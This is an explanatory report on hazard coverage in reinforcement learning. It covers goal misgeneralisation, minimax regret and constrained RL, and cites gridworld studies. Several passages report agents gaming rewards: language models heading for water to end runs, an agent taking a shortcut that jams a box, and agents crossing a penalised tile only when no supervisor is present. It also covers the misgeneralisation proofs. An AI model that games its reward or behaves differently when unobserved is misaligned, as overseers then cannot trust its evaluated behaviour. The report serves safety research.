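# Hazard Coverage in Reinforcement Learning: Whether Training Environments and Rewards Must Include Every Danger Met in Use

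## Hazards, training environments and rewards: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers use the method for board games, robot control, energy storage and driving, and also to train language models that operate software. Much of the learning takes place in simulation because training a robot through real accidents, such as falls down stairs, is expensive. The dangers an agent learns to avoid therefore depend on what its designers include in the training environment and what they penalise through the reward. There is dispute over how much real-world danger the environment and reward must cover.

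### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a mail room to the offices on one floor of a building. The state of the world at each moment includes the robot's position, its battery charge, which doors are open and where people are standing. The robot chooses an action, such as rolling forward, turning or stopping. The state then changes by rules that may include chance (a wheel slips, somebody steps out of a room), and the reward function assigns a number to the change. The reward might be +50 for a delivery, which ends the run, and −1 for every step. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses the same two values in a suite of small test worlds laid out on square grids.

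The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions, written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Its return is the total reward over a run:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less, though it can be 1 where runs have a definite end. With γ = 1, a delivery in 20 steps has a return of 50 − 20 = 30, and a shortcut of 12 steps has a return of 38. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, so it favours the shortcut even if that route crosses a freshly painted floor, because the return is still 38.

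Designers rarely want a robot that works in only one setting, so researchers train on some levels and test on others. A level is one concrete version of the environment, with a particular floor plan, furniture and office to reach. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure for Procgen, a collection of computer-generated games from OpenAI. Researchers train on 200 fixed levels of a game for 25 million steps, then test on the full range of levels. The generalization gap is the average return on the training levels minus the average on the test levels. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on the gap alone, because a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero. Average returns can also hide rare dangers. If the robot falls downstairs once in 1,000 deliveries and the penalty for each fall is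 100 points, its average return drops by a tenth of a point.

### Hazards, coverage and shift

A hazard is a state or condition of the world that leads to harm if the agent enters it or handles it badly, such as an open staircase, a wet floor or a hand in a closing door. The research literature has no settled term for this. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviews 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and finds no general definition of risk. Its closest term, "risk factor", covers the dangerous features of an environment that an agent should avoid or mitigate, though the paper accepts that deciding what counts as one is partly subjective. A staircase is a hazard because people would mind the fall, whatever the reward function contains.

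The true objective is what the designers want, including the avoidance of harms they did not write into the reward. Leike and colleagues separate this objective from the reward in their gridworlds. Each world has a reward function R, from which the agent learns, and a hidden performance function R\*, which the researchers use to judge the agent, though nobody has R\* written down outside toy environments. The researchers call a problem a robustness problem if R and R\* are the same, and a specification problem if they differ.

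Coverage is the extent to which the hazards possible in use also appear in training, often enough and with the right penalty. It depends on both the environment and the reward. A penalty of 1,000 points for falling downstairs has no effect on a robot that trains on a floor without stairs, because the robot never incurs it.

Coverage also does not require a copy of the whole building, at least for learning the task. *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (2026) examined agents that operate software through its graphical interface. Performance suffered when valid solutions went unrewarded or when training left out data records that the agents later met in use, whereas including unneeded features mainly added detours. The paper advises builders to keep rewards and data complete and to cut back on features. These results concern capability and come from one base model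 and one simulator. Applying them to safety would be rash, because a feature the task does not need can still be a hazard, as a staircase is for a robot that delivers on a single floor.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. The phrase hides a good deal. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, find that researchers use it inconsistently, and they separate five things that can change. For the robot these would be:

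- where its runs begin (in the basement instead of the mail room);
- how it observes the world (dust on the camera);
- how its chosen actions become movement (motors that respond late);
- how the world responds (a wet floor on which the wheels slide);
- how rewards arise (late deliveries now cost more).

No learning method performed best under every change they examined, and none of the published studies they selected had tested changes to observation or to the execution of actions. A robot that copes with rearranged furniture may therefore still fail on wet floors. A shift is also different from a missing hazard. Repainting a corridor is a shift that adds no new danger, and a staircase can cause harm even in the levels the robot trained on if the reward has no penalty for it.

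### The claim, and three ways to fall short of it

This report examines the claim that every hazard an agent may meet in use must already be present, and correctly penalised, in training. "Every hazard" can mean every kind of hazard, such as staircases, or every arrangement, meaning where and when a hazard appears and with what else. A team might be able to list every kind, but there are far too many arrangements to list. On a 10-by-10 grid, the largest size Leike and colleagues use, one staircase, one starting square and one office can be placed in 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 ways. For each of those layouts, there are more than ten trillion ways to place ten people on the remaining squares. Anyone who trains an agent for a real building therefore relies on some generalisation across arrangements. The serious disagreement is about how far that generalisation can be relied on, and whether it can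 ever extend to a new kind of hazard.

A hazard can be missing from training because nothing of its kind appears there. For example, the robot might train only on flat floors and then work in a building with an open staircase. Its policy still produces an action at the top of the stairs, but no training run included stairs to shape that action. The robot may stop if the edge looks like a wall, or roll on if the edge looks like more floor.

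A kind of hazard may also appear in training only rarely, or only in some arrangements. Suppose staircases in training always lie at the far end of a corridor. A policy that slows down at the ends of corridors then scores as well as one that slows down at staircases. The two policies first behave differently when the robot meets stairs beside an office door.

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, trained a simulated goods vehicle to reach a destination, spend little time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle, with every object placed at random in each run. In 500 random trials it passed, reaching the goal 60.8% of the time against a required 60% and spending an average of 15.5 time steps in unsafe zones against a limit of 20. The verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.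 Random placement allowed such starts in training, but nothing made them common. Success fell to 57.6% and time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle missed both requirements, although its collision rate of 7.6% stayed under the 10% limit. The drop in success could be chance in a sample of that size. The rise in time in unsafe zones looks more substantial, though some of it may only mean that such starts are harder for any policy.

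In the remaining case, the hazard appears in training but the reward ignores it or penalizes it by the wrong amount. Suppose every level has a staircase, each step scores −1, and a fall ends the run with no further penalty. Runs are cut off after 100 steps, the limit Leike and colleagues use. A half-trained robot that wanders for 100 steps without finding the office scores −100. One that drives down the stairs on its fifth step scores −5, so training reinforces the fall. A penalty of 50 for falling does not fix this, because −55 is still better than −100. A robot that already delivers reliably has no reason to take the stairs, so the faulty reward matters while the task is still too hard for the agent.

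*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports the same trade-off in practice. When researchers trained language models in Leike and colleagues' island world, which has water tiles to avoid, the smaller models learned to head for the water. They apparently mistook it for the goal, since entering either one ends the run, and a quick end lost fewer points than a long search. A 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal in one training run, but not consistently across runs. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues remark that the field often leaves it to experts in each application to set such point values correctly.

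In Leike and colleagues' terms, a staircase to which the reward function gives the wrong value is a specification problem. A staircase that is missing from training or oddly placed can cause a robot to fail even if its reward function is faultless. The two problems need different remedies, but one system may need both. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes a drone agent that its evaluators judged safe only in conditions close to its training, with obstacles of fixed size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. They added training stages at each wind level and separately changed the reward to penalise the drone for passing too close to obstacles.

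### How the question arose

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed systems. Two of the five bear directly on hazard coverage, and the paper illustrates both with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses negative side effects and distribution shift. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path if that is quicker, which is a negative side effect. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also holds electrical sockets, walls and much else, and "it may not be feasible to identify and penalize every possible disruption." Distribution shift occurs when a robot is used in conditions that differ from its training. Harsh cleaning agents that worked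 well on a factory floor could do damage in an office, and a robot that had never met a pet might try to wash one with soap. The paper's main concern is that a system outside its training conditions may perform badly while wrongly judging its performance to be good.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that hard-coded avoidance works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. Its example is a robot helicopter programmed to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. The paper expresses doubt that this approach would work for an agent running a power grid. It also says that general methods against side effects would not replace testing or careful thought about how each system might fail.

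In 2017, Leike and colleagues used gridworlds to turn several of these problems into small experiments, and called the explicit listing of safety constraints labour-intensive and brittle. Two years later, in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) wrote that agents would ideally meet so wide a range of situations in training that they could learn about "every possible danger", but that this is often impractical. They tested how safe agents remained on unseen levels after training on only a few, and found that agents with perfect training records still ran into lava.

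### Three answers, and the evidence on them

One answer is that training should cover everything within set limits. Safety engineers define an operating domain, the set of conditions in which the system should work. They then ask for evidence that training covers this domain adequately, as in Imrie and colleagues' method.

Another approach is to vary training and rely on generalization. Domain randomization draws levels at random from a broad range, in the hope that the real world will fall inside or near it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes unsupervised environment design as a method in which a teacher program designs levels for the agent, usually to maximize regret. Regret is the gap between the return the agent earns on a level and the best return possible there. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*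 (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) gives the method's aim as robustness to unfamiliar scenarios.

The third is to build agents that can handle hazards nobody listed. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet novel situations, and that they should recognise these situations and ask a mentor what to do. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) explores caution for an agent with no mentor.

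The evidence on these answers comes in several forms, and a result in one form seldom applies directly to another. A proof holds for every case that meets its assumptions, so what remains to dispute is whether those assumptions hold. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee, for instance, depends on the mentor and on knowledge transferring between similar states. Kirk and colleagues observe that without some such assumption, one can construct collections of levels on which generalization is impossible, but it remains open whether real buildings resemble those collections. Calculations on a reward function show which behaviour scores highest, though an agent may never find that behaviour.

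Controlled experiments let researchers remove a single hazard from training and see what happens, mostly in worlds far simpler than an office floor. Researchers have to measure safety separately from skill. Slutzky and Slor (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that the ability to do a task often carries over to unseen tasks when the ability to do it safely does not. Driverless cars meet hazards that no experimenter arranged, but outsiders usually do not know what the training contained. From a crash report alone, they can rarely tell whether a hazard was absent from training, rare in it, or penalized too lightly. Structured hazard analysis looks for hazards before any accident, and its results depend on what the analysts can imagine. Estimating how many hazards they missed requires statistical methods and assumptions about how the unseen hazards relate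 to those already found.

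## What can be proved about hazards missing from training

A short argument shows that training cannot by itself settle how an agent should treat a hazard it never met. Suppose the delivery robot trained only on grey floors, and its new building has a strip of red floor. The strip may be harmless linoleum or fresh resin that ruins the wheels. Let R₁ be a reward function that charges nothing extra for red floor and R₂ one that charges 100 points for it, and let the two agree about everything else. The argument has three steps:

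1. No training level contains red floor, so R₁ and R₂ give the same score to everything that happens in training. The robot's data are identical whichever function expresses what the designers want.
2. A training algorithm computes a policy from its data, its starting weights and some random draws. If all of these are the same, so is the policy.
3. That one policy does something at the red strip. If it crosses, it does badly under R₂. If it goes round, it wastes time under R₁.

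A larger network or a million more grey levels would not help, because the data would still be the same under both functions.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies there, even if the scores differ. If the goals call for very different behaviour elsewhere, and the training method may return any agent that acts optimally in training, it may return one that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. One of their examples is a model trained on an engineer's labels to spot faulty code. Even if every label is right, predicting whether the code works and predicting what the engineer would say score equally well in training, but they give different answers when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to see.

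### The red floor in numbers

Suppose the route across the red strip takes 3 steps and the way round takes 7. Each step costs 1 point, and crossing costs a further 100 if the floor is harmful. If p is the probability of harm, crossing costs 3 + 100p on average and going round costs 7. Crossing is better only if

3 + 100p < 7, that is, p < 0.04.

Nothing in training fixes p. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of data, makes this exact:

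P(harm | data) / P(no harm | data) = [P(data | harm) / P(data | no harm)] × [P(harm) / P(no harm)]

The training data are equally probable whether or not red floor is harmful, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds after training equal the odds before. However long they train on grey floors, a learner that starts with p at 1% crosses the red floor and one that starts at 10% goes round it. Most agents don't store this probability. Their prior assumptions lie in the network's design, its starting weights and any earlier training, which together determine whether the network responds to red floor as it does to grey.

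Some experience of red floors would change this. Suppose the robot had crossed 74 red strips without harm, picked at random from the buildings where it will work. If 4% or more of the red strips in those buildings were harmful, the probability of 74 harmless crossings would be below 5% (0.96⁷⁴ ≈ 0.049).

Going round a harmless strip loses 4 points, whereas crossing a harmful one loses 96. A robot that avoids every unfamiliar surface therefore never loses more than 4 points here. This is a good argument for caution, but only where there is a familiar alternative. Suppose the way round crosses an equally unfamiliar blue floor, and exactly one of the two floors is harmful. A wrong choice then loses 96 or 104 points, and even the best randomised choice has an expected loss of about 50 in the worse case.

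Caution can also stop an agent from learning that an action is safe. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) examines AIXI, a mathematically idealised agent that weighs up every computable environment and acts optimally on its beliefs. The paper constructs a prior that puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some arbitrary policy, but gives zero reward for ever after any departure. Although its reasoning is ideal, an agent with this prior keeps to the policy, so it never sees evidence against the belief that departing from it is disastrous.

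### Finding out

Suppose the robot can test the floor first, and the test takes one step and is always accurate. The robot then loses 1 + 3 = 4 points if the floor is harmless and 1 + 7 = 8 if it is harmful, or 4 + 4p on average. Testing is the best choice for any p between about 0.01 and 0.75. But it is not optimal in either case, because a robot that already knew whether the floor was harmful would skip the test.

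Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) prove in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this can happen whenever limited training leaves several environments consistent with the data. The best policy under that uncertainty may take actions that are suboptimal in every one of those environments. Ordinary training maximises return as if one environment were certain, so it gives the agent no incentive to learn such actions. In one experiment, an agent had to name the item in a picture and lost a point for each wrong guess. It learned to give one fixed answer per picture, and on new pictures it repeated its wrong answers instead of trying others.

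An agent can also learn about hazards by asking a mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that for an agent that learns only by trying, an untried action "could lead to paradise or disaster". They give the agent a mentor and assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations. They prove that even then, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, although the mentor would never cause one.

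The construction divides the range of situations into narrow sections, each with its own safe action, so advice about one section doesn't help in any other. With a million decisions, 10,000 sections and 1,000 requests for help, the agent gets no advice about at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrongly in about half of them. Each wrong decision carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of getting through all million decisions safely is below 1 in 50,000.

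If the mentor's policy comes from a known family that is simple enough to learn by standard methods, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both shrink towards zero. So the impossibility comes from allowing safe behaviour to vary without any pattern.

### Hazards that are present but rare

A related problem arises when a hazard does appear in training, but so rarely that ignoring it barely lowers the agent's reward. Researchers describe this in terms of a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the true objective in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same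 place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out how rare is too rare. For the delivery robot, let the true objective be to deliver parcels without falling downstairs. Let the proxy goal be to deliver them quickly and slow down only at the ends of corridors. The definitions, with returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are these:

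- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true objective, as when stairs appear only at the ends of corridors.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best true return, as when there are stairs beside an office door.
- The training share α is the proportion of C-distinguishing levels in training, and the deployment share β is their proportion in use. All other levels are non-distinguishing, and β is larger than α.
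- The tolerance ε describes how well training works. Training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, and it could be any such policy.

Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return over a fixed distribution of levels. If α ≤ ε, this training could produce a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls more than β × C short of the best true return there.

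Suppose one training level in a hundred has stairs beside an office door (α = 0.01), and every level in the new building does (β = 1). The proof constructs a bad policy. In each of these distinguishing levels, the policy does something that is best for the proxy goal but loses more than C = 0.9 of true return. In every other level, it does what is best for both the proxy goal and the true objective. In training, it loses return only in the 1% of levels that are distinguishing, and at most 1 in each, so its average loss is at most 0.01, within the tolerance of ε = 0.02. In the new building it loses more than 0.9 on average, and since no return exceeds 1, it earns less than 0.1.

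A policy that fails this badly in every distinguishing level loses more than α × C in training, so the tolerance rules it out once α × C reaches ε. With these numbers, distinguishing levels stop being too rare when α is about 2.2%. Training to a smaller ε also helps. At a share of 1%, the tolerance rules the policy out once ε is no more than 0.009.

But hazards can be common in training overall while each kind is rare. Suppose training includes ten kinds of hazard, each in a separate 1% of levels. Hazards then appear in 10% of levels, yet a policy that ignores two kinds completely loses at most 0.02 and still passes. A designer who counts hazardous levels without separating them by kind or arrangement will overestimate the protection they give.

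### Minimax regret as an objective

Theorem 2 in the same paper concerns a different training objective, based on regret, a policy's shortfall from the best possible return in a level. Write G(π; Λ) for the average regret of policy π when levels come from a distribution Λ. Minimax regret training looks for the policy that achieves

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ).

An adversary chooses the distribution of levels on which the policy has the most regret, and the policy is trained to make that maximum regret as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its true return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, for any deployment distribution over the levels available to the adversary.

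Because the policy can observe which level it is in, a single policy can be best in every level. Its regret is zero whatever the adversary does, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε under every distribution, including the deployment distribution. This bound does not depend on the shares α and β. The robot that ignores stairs beside office doors has a regret above 0.9 in levels with such stairs. The adversary can fill training with those levels, so a tolerance of 0.02 excludes that robot's policy.

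Conversely, a policy that is within ε of the best under every possible distribution of these levels must be within ε of the minimax regret optimum. Other training methods may happen to find such a policy, but anyone who wants protection against every shift over these levels is looking for a minimax regret policy. The guarantee also holds with an imperfect adversary. If the adversary's choice always comes within 0.05 of the largest regret, the bound in the example rises from 0.02 to 0.07.

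Comparing the theorems makes minimax regret look slightly better than it is, because ε measures different things in each. In Theorem 1, ε is a tolerance on average performance over a fixed set of levels, which ordinary training can often make small. In Theorem 2, it is a tolerance on the worst case over all levels, which is much harder to make small. Theorem 2 therefore avoids much of the difficulty of rare hazards by assuming that training succeeds.

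An adversary that simply minimized return could choose a level where the office is behind a locked door and every policy scores zero, which teaches the robot nothing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that maximizing regret avoids this problem because regret is low both on levels that are too easy, where the agent already does well, and on unsolvable levels, where even the best policy fails. Levels with high regret are therefore hard but solvable.

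### Whether the adversary can reach the hazard

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that they can train in distinguishing levels. An adversary that can place stairs, boxes and people anywhere on a grey floor will never produce red resin. Even if the robot's regret is zero in every level the adversary can build, the indistinguishability argument still applies to the red strip. With minimax regret, a hazard need not be common in the designers' own sample of levels, but the designers must still make it possible and the adversary must find it.

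Training does not automatically find it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* gives the usual guarantee, which holds if the agent and the adversary reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy alone. Practical training may not reach that equilibrium. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze experiments, current methods reduced goal misgeneralization but did not always prevent it.

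Theorem 2 also requires the agent to see everything relevant about its level. If the adversary can build harmless and harmful red floors that look alike, no policy is best in every level, and the first step of the proof fails. If the robot crosses with probability q, its expected regret is 4(1 − q) on harmless floor and 96q on harmful floor. Its worst-case expected regret is lowest at q = 0.04, where both equal 3.84. A perfectly trained minimax regret robot therefore crosses one red strip in 25 on average, even in a building where every red strip is harmful.

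For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker bound of ε plus a gap. The gap is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve, minus the lowest regret any policy can achieve in deployment. In the building where all red floors are harmful, the second term is 0 because a robot made for that building would always go round, so the gap is 3.84 − 0 = 3.84 points.

Unavoidable regret can also stop an agent from learning. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that an adversary will keep choosing levels where regret can fall no further, even when the agent could still improve elsewhere. The adversary would never choose a staircase level on which the robot needlessly loses 3 points, because the regret on red floors is always 3.84. Their refined objective keeps the worst-case guarantee and also requires good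 behaviour on the remaining levels. In their experiments, an algorithm based on this objective kept learning after the standard method had stalled.

### Whether the reward is right there

The other assumption is that the reward favours the true objective in the levels the adversary finds. If it does not, the adversary makes matters worse. Suppose the designers build red floors into the simulator but forget the 100-point penalty for crossing them. A robot that goes round them then has a regret of 4, while one that crosses has none, so the adversary picks levels with red floors, which trains the robot to cross them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that rewards may well be wrong in such rare cases, and suggest treating the true goal as uncertain there, as inverse reward design does.

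Without further assumptions, an agent cannot work out where its reward is wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* by pairing worlds with opposite rewards. For any world in which the true reward R of each state lies between 0 and 1 and some fault distorts what the agent observes, there is a second world in which the true reward is 1 − R and a different fault produces the same observations. The agent behaves identically in both, so its true returns over t steps add up to t, and a higher return in one world means an equally lower return in the other.

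"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if every fault in the reward signal is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. Its example is a house robot whose reward sensor shows the maximum whenever it stands in the shower. The robot can't tell whether this reading is faulty or the reward for baking cakes is. To get positive results, the paper assumes that faults affect a limited number of states. It also allows for a set of states, such as those in the laboratory, where the designers have made sure that the reward is correct.

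Learning the reward from data instead of writing it by hand has a similar problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) considers a reward learned in one environment and used in another. If the agent can reach very different states in the two, the learned reward in the new environment depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some explanations of the data over others. For some methods, even much smaller differences in how the environment responds to the agent's actions can leave the learned reward almost unconstrained.

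### Possible failures and likely ones

Theorem 1 and the lemma of Friedl and colleagues show that a bad outcome is possible, but not how probable it is. Both allow training to return any policy that scores well enough, even one that drives down the stairs only when exactly seven people are in view. Training is more likely to produce some policies than others, and it rarely produces one so contrived. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model this tendency.

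The indistinguishability argument also applies only when the learner never had the relevant information in any form. Many current agents start from a language model trained on a great deal of text about wet floors, solvents and accidents. Red resin may be missing from such an agent's reinforcement learning levels while its earlier data describe what resin does to wheels. Those data can make harm more probable than no harm, in which case the first step of the argument no longer holds. The agent could still predict the damage correctly and cross anyway, if training had taught it to give weight only to delivery times.

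Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how learners choose when training leaves the choice open. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one goal and then another. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were far from random. A single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs not used in the fitting.

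The preferences also depended on the agents' training histories. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and Brown and Young could predict much of the behaviour from the sequence of training goals alone. Shape usually mattered more than colour. These are small agents in simple mazes, with objects to seek and no dangers to avoid, so the results are of little use for estimating how often a robot would cross resin. They suggest that researchers can measure a learner's prior assumptions, but give no reason to expect those assumptions to be safe. A network that attends to shape more than colour might well treat a flat red floor like any other floor.

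## When the hazard is present but the reward ignores or underprices it

In one of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The agent can push the box but can't pull it. Pushing it down opens the shorter route but jams it in a corner permanently. Pushing it right makes the route longer, but the agent can push it back later. The reward is the usual 50 points for the goal and −1 per step, and ignores the box. The hidden performance function also subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner.

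If the short route takes 5 steps and the long one 7, their returns are 45 and 43, so training favours the short route even though its performance score is lower, at 35 against 43. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to earn high rewards and disregarded whether the box could be moved back. A richer environment would not have helped, because the box was already there in every run.

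The gap between return and performance, 10 points here, measures the harm that the reward leaves out. Anyone who tested the agent on return alone would rate it near perfect. Performance is not a pure measure of safety, though. An agent that stands still for all 100 steps never harms the box, yet it scores −100, far below the agent that jams it. The function also fits only this level, and Leike and colleagues call the search for versions that generalise an open problem. (General penalties on an agent's impact are one attempt.)

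Leike and colleagues argue that it is fair to judge an agent by a rule it never sees, because designers do leave such rules out of rewards and agents should follow an objective in spirit rather than to the letter. They add that an agent that falls into lava loses reward, so training pushes it to improve, whereas a faulty reward gives it no reason to correct the fault. In the box level, more training only makes the agent take the shortcut more reliably.

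Penalising a hazard in only some runs may not be enough either. In another of their gridworlds, the agent loses 30 points for stepping on a yellow tile, but only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the runs. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Both algorithms learned to cross the tile when the supervisor was absent.

### What a rare harm has to cost

Suppose a shortcut saves the delivery robot 10 points but carries a 2% chance of harm. If the penalty for harm is L, the shortcut is worth 10 − 0.02L points on average, so training favours it unless L exceeds 500. If the simulated floors have too much grip, so that only 0.2% of crossings in training cause harm, the average becomes 10 − 0.002L, and L must exceed 5,000 to discourage the shortcut. In general, the penalty must exceed g/p, where g is the shortcut's gain and p is the rate of harm in training.

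An accurate penalty can therefore fail. Suppose the designers judge the harm to be as bad as losing 1,000 points and set L to that. In the real building, the shortcut loses 10 points on average (10 − 20), but in training it gains 8 (10 − 2), so the robot learns to take it.

Multiplying the penalty by ten corrects this error but creates others. Suppose a different shortcut is worth 30 points and carries a 1% risk of the same harm, which the simulator reproduces at its true rate. With the original penalty of 1,000, the shortcut gains 20 points on average, so the robot should take it. Raising the penalty to 10,000 makes the shortcut appear to lose 70 points, so the robot avoids it and gives up an average of 20 points each time. A single multiplier works only if training understates every hazard by the same factor.

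A larger penalty also has no effect if the robot never incurs it. If each crossing has a 0.2% chance of causing harm, there is a 13.5% chance that 1,000 crossings will all be harmless.

The agent's own estimates can add to the error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent may still choose a collision with a penalty of 100 if its learned value estimates extrapolate poorly. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimates of future cost as a key cause of safety violations during training. Its method stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds a cost near them. This reduced violations with little loss of performance, but the memory holds only dangers the agent has met. *BCPPO* (2026) instead adds a penalty where several separately trained cost estimates disagree, since rare events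 provide little data for those estimates.

### Capping harm instead of pricing it

Constrained reinforcement learning leaves harm out of the reward and limits it separately. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers fix the fine before training, and if trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, designers choose an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

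Formally, each harmful event has a cost, and training looks for the policy that achieves

maximum J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected return, J_C the expected total cost of a run and d the cap. A common method maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d). The multiplier λ acts as the fine. It rises while the average cost exceeds the cap and falls, to zero at the lowest, while the cost is below it.

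Suppose the cap is 0.01 harms per run. A robot that always takes the 10-point shortcut causes an average of 0.02 harms per run, so the fine per harm, λ, rises towards 500. The best policy under this cap takes the shortcut in half of its runs, which meets the cap exactly. But if the shortcut causes harm only 0.2% of the time in training, always taking it produces 0.002 harms per run, which is below the cap. The fine then drops to zero, and the robot takes the shortcut every time and causes twice the permitted harm in use. A cap therefore saves designers from having to set the fine themselves, but the harm must still occur at the right rate in training.

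A cap on average cost can also fail when a hazard is rare in training but common in use. Suppose 1% of training levels contain a staircase, and the robot drives down it every time, at a cost of 1. Its average cost is 0.01, which passes a cap of 0.02. If half the levels in its new building have staircases, its average cost there is 0.5, or 25 times the cap. Training included the hazard at the right cost, but the cap still allowed the robot to drive down every staircase because staircases were rare. The tolerance on average return in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem allows the same kind of failure.

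Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the others. Its average cost of 10 is well under their cap of 25, but one run in ten has a cost of four times the cap. When they tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, the average cost of the worst tenth of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the cap.

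Eight of the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task also broke the cap on average, so the title fits few of these policies. The exception had an average cost of 19 and a worst-tenth cost of 139. It also did little of its task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for other algorithms.

Caps can also fail when the population changes. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms on simulated diabetes care. Policies that met their safety constraints on the training patients frequently violated safety requirements on new ones. Because the patients differed in how their bodies respond to insulin, the result shows that the guarantee depends on the training distribution. It provides little evidence about rare hazards.

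### What the remedies cost in caution

A stricter penalty or cap can sharply reduce task performance without making the agent safe. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraint on a navigation task full of hazards. As the constraints tightened, returns fell towards zero while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130, and none of the 17 settings they measured met the cap.

Results were much better for simulated running robots with a speed limit, where several methods stayed within the cap and still earned high returns. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is because runs that are both safe and productive are common in the running tasks and scarce in the navigation tasks. However, every running task had at least one method that kept the worst-tenth cost within the cap, and no navigation task did, so other differences between the two kinds of task could also explain the result.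 McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe another drawback of strictness. Risk-averse agents explore cautiously, so they often settle for poor policies and sometimes never achieve the goal.

#### Limits for each level

A cap can apply to each level separately instead of to the average. The robot that drives down every staircase then violates the cap, because its cost is 1 in any level with stairs. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026) note that under an average budget, even the best policy may exceed the budget in some contexts if it stays below it in others. Their method can enforce the budget in every context if some policy can meet it in all of them.

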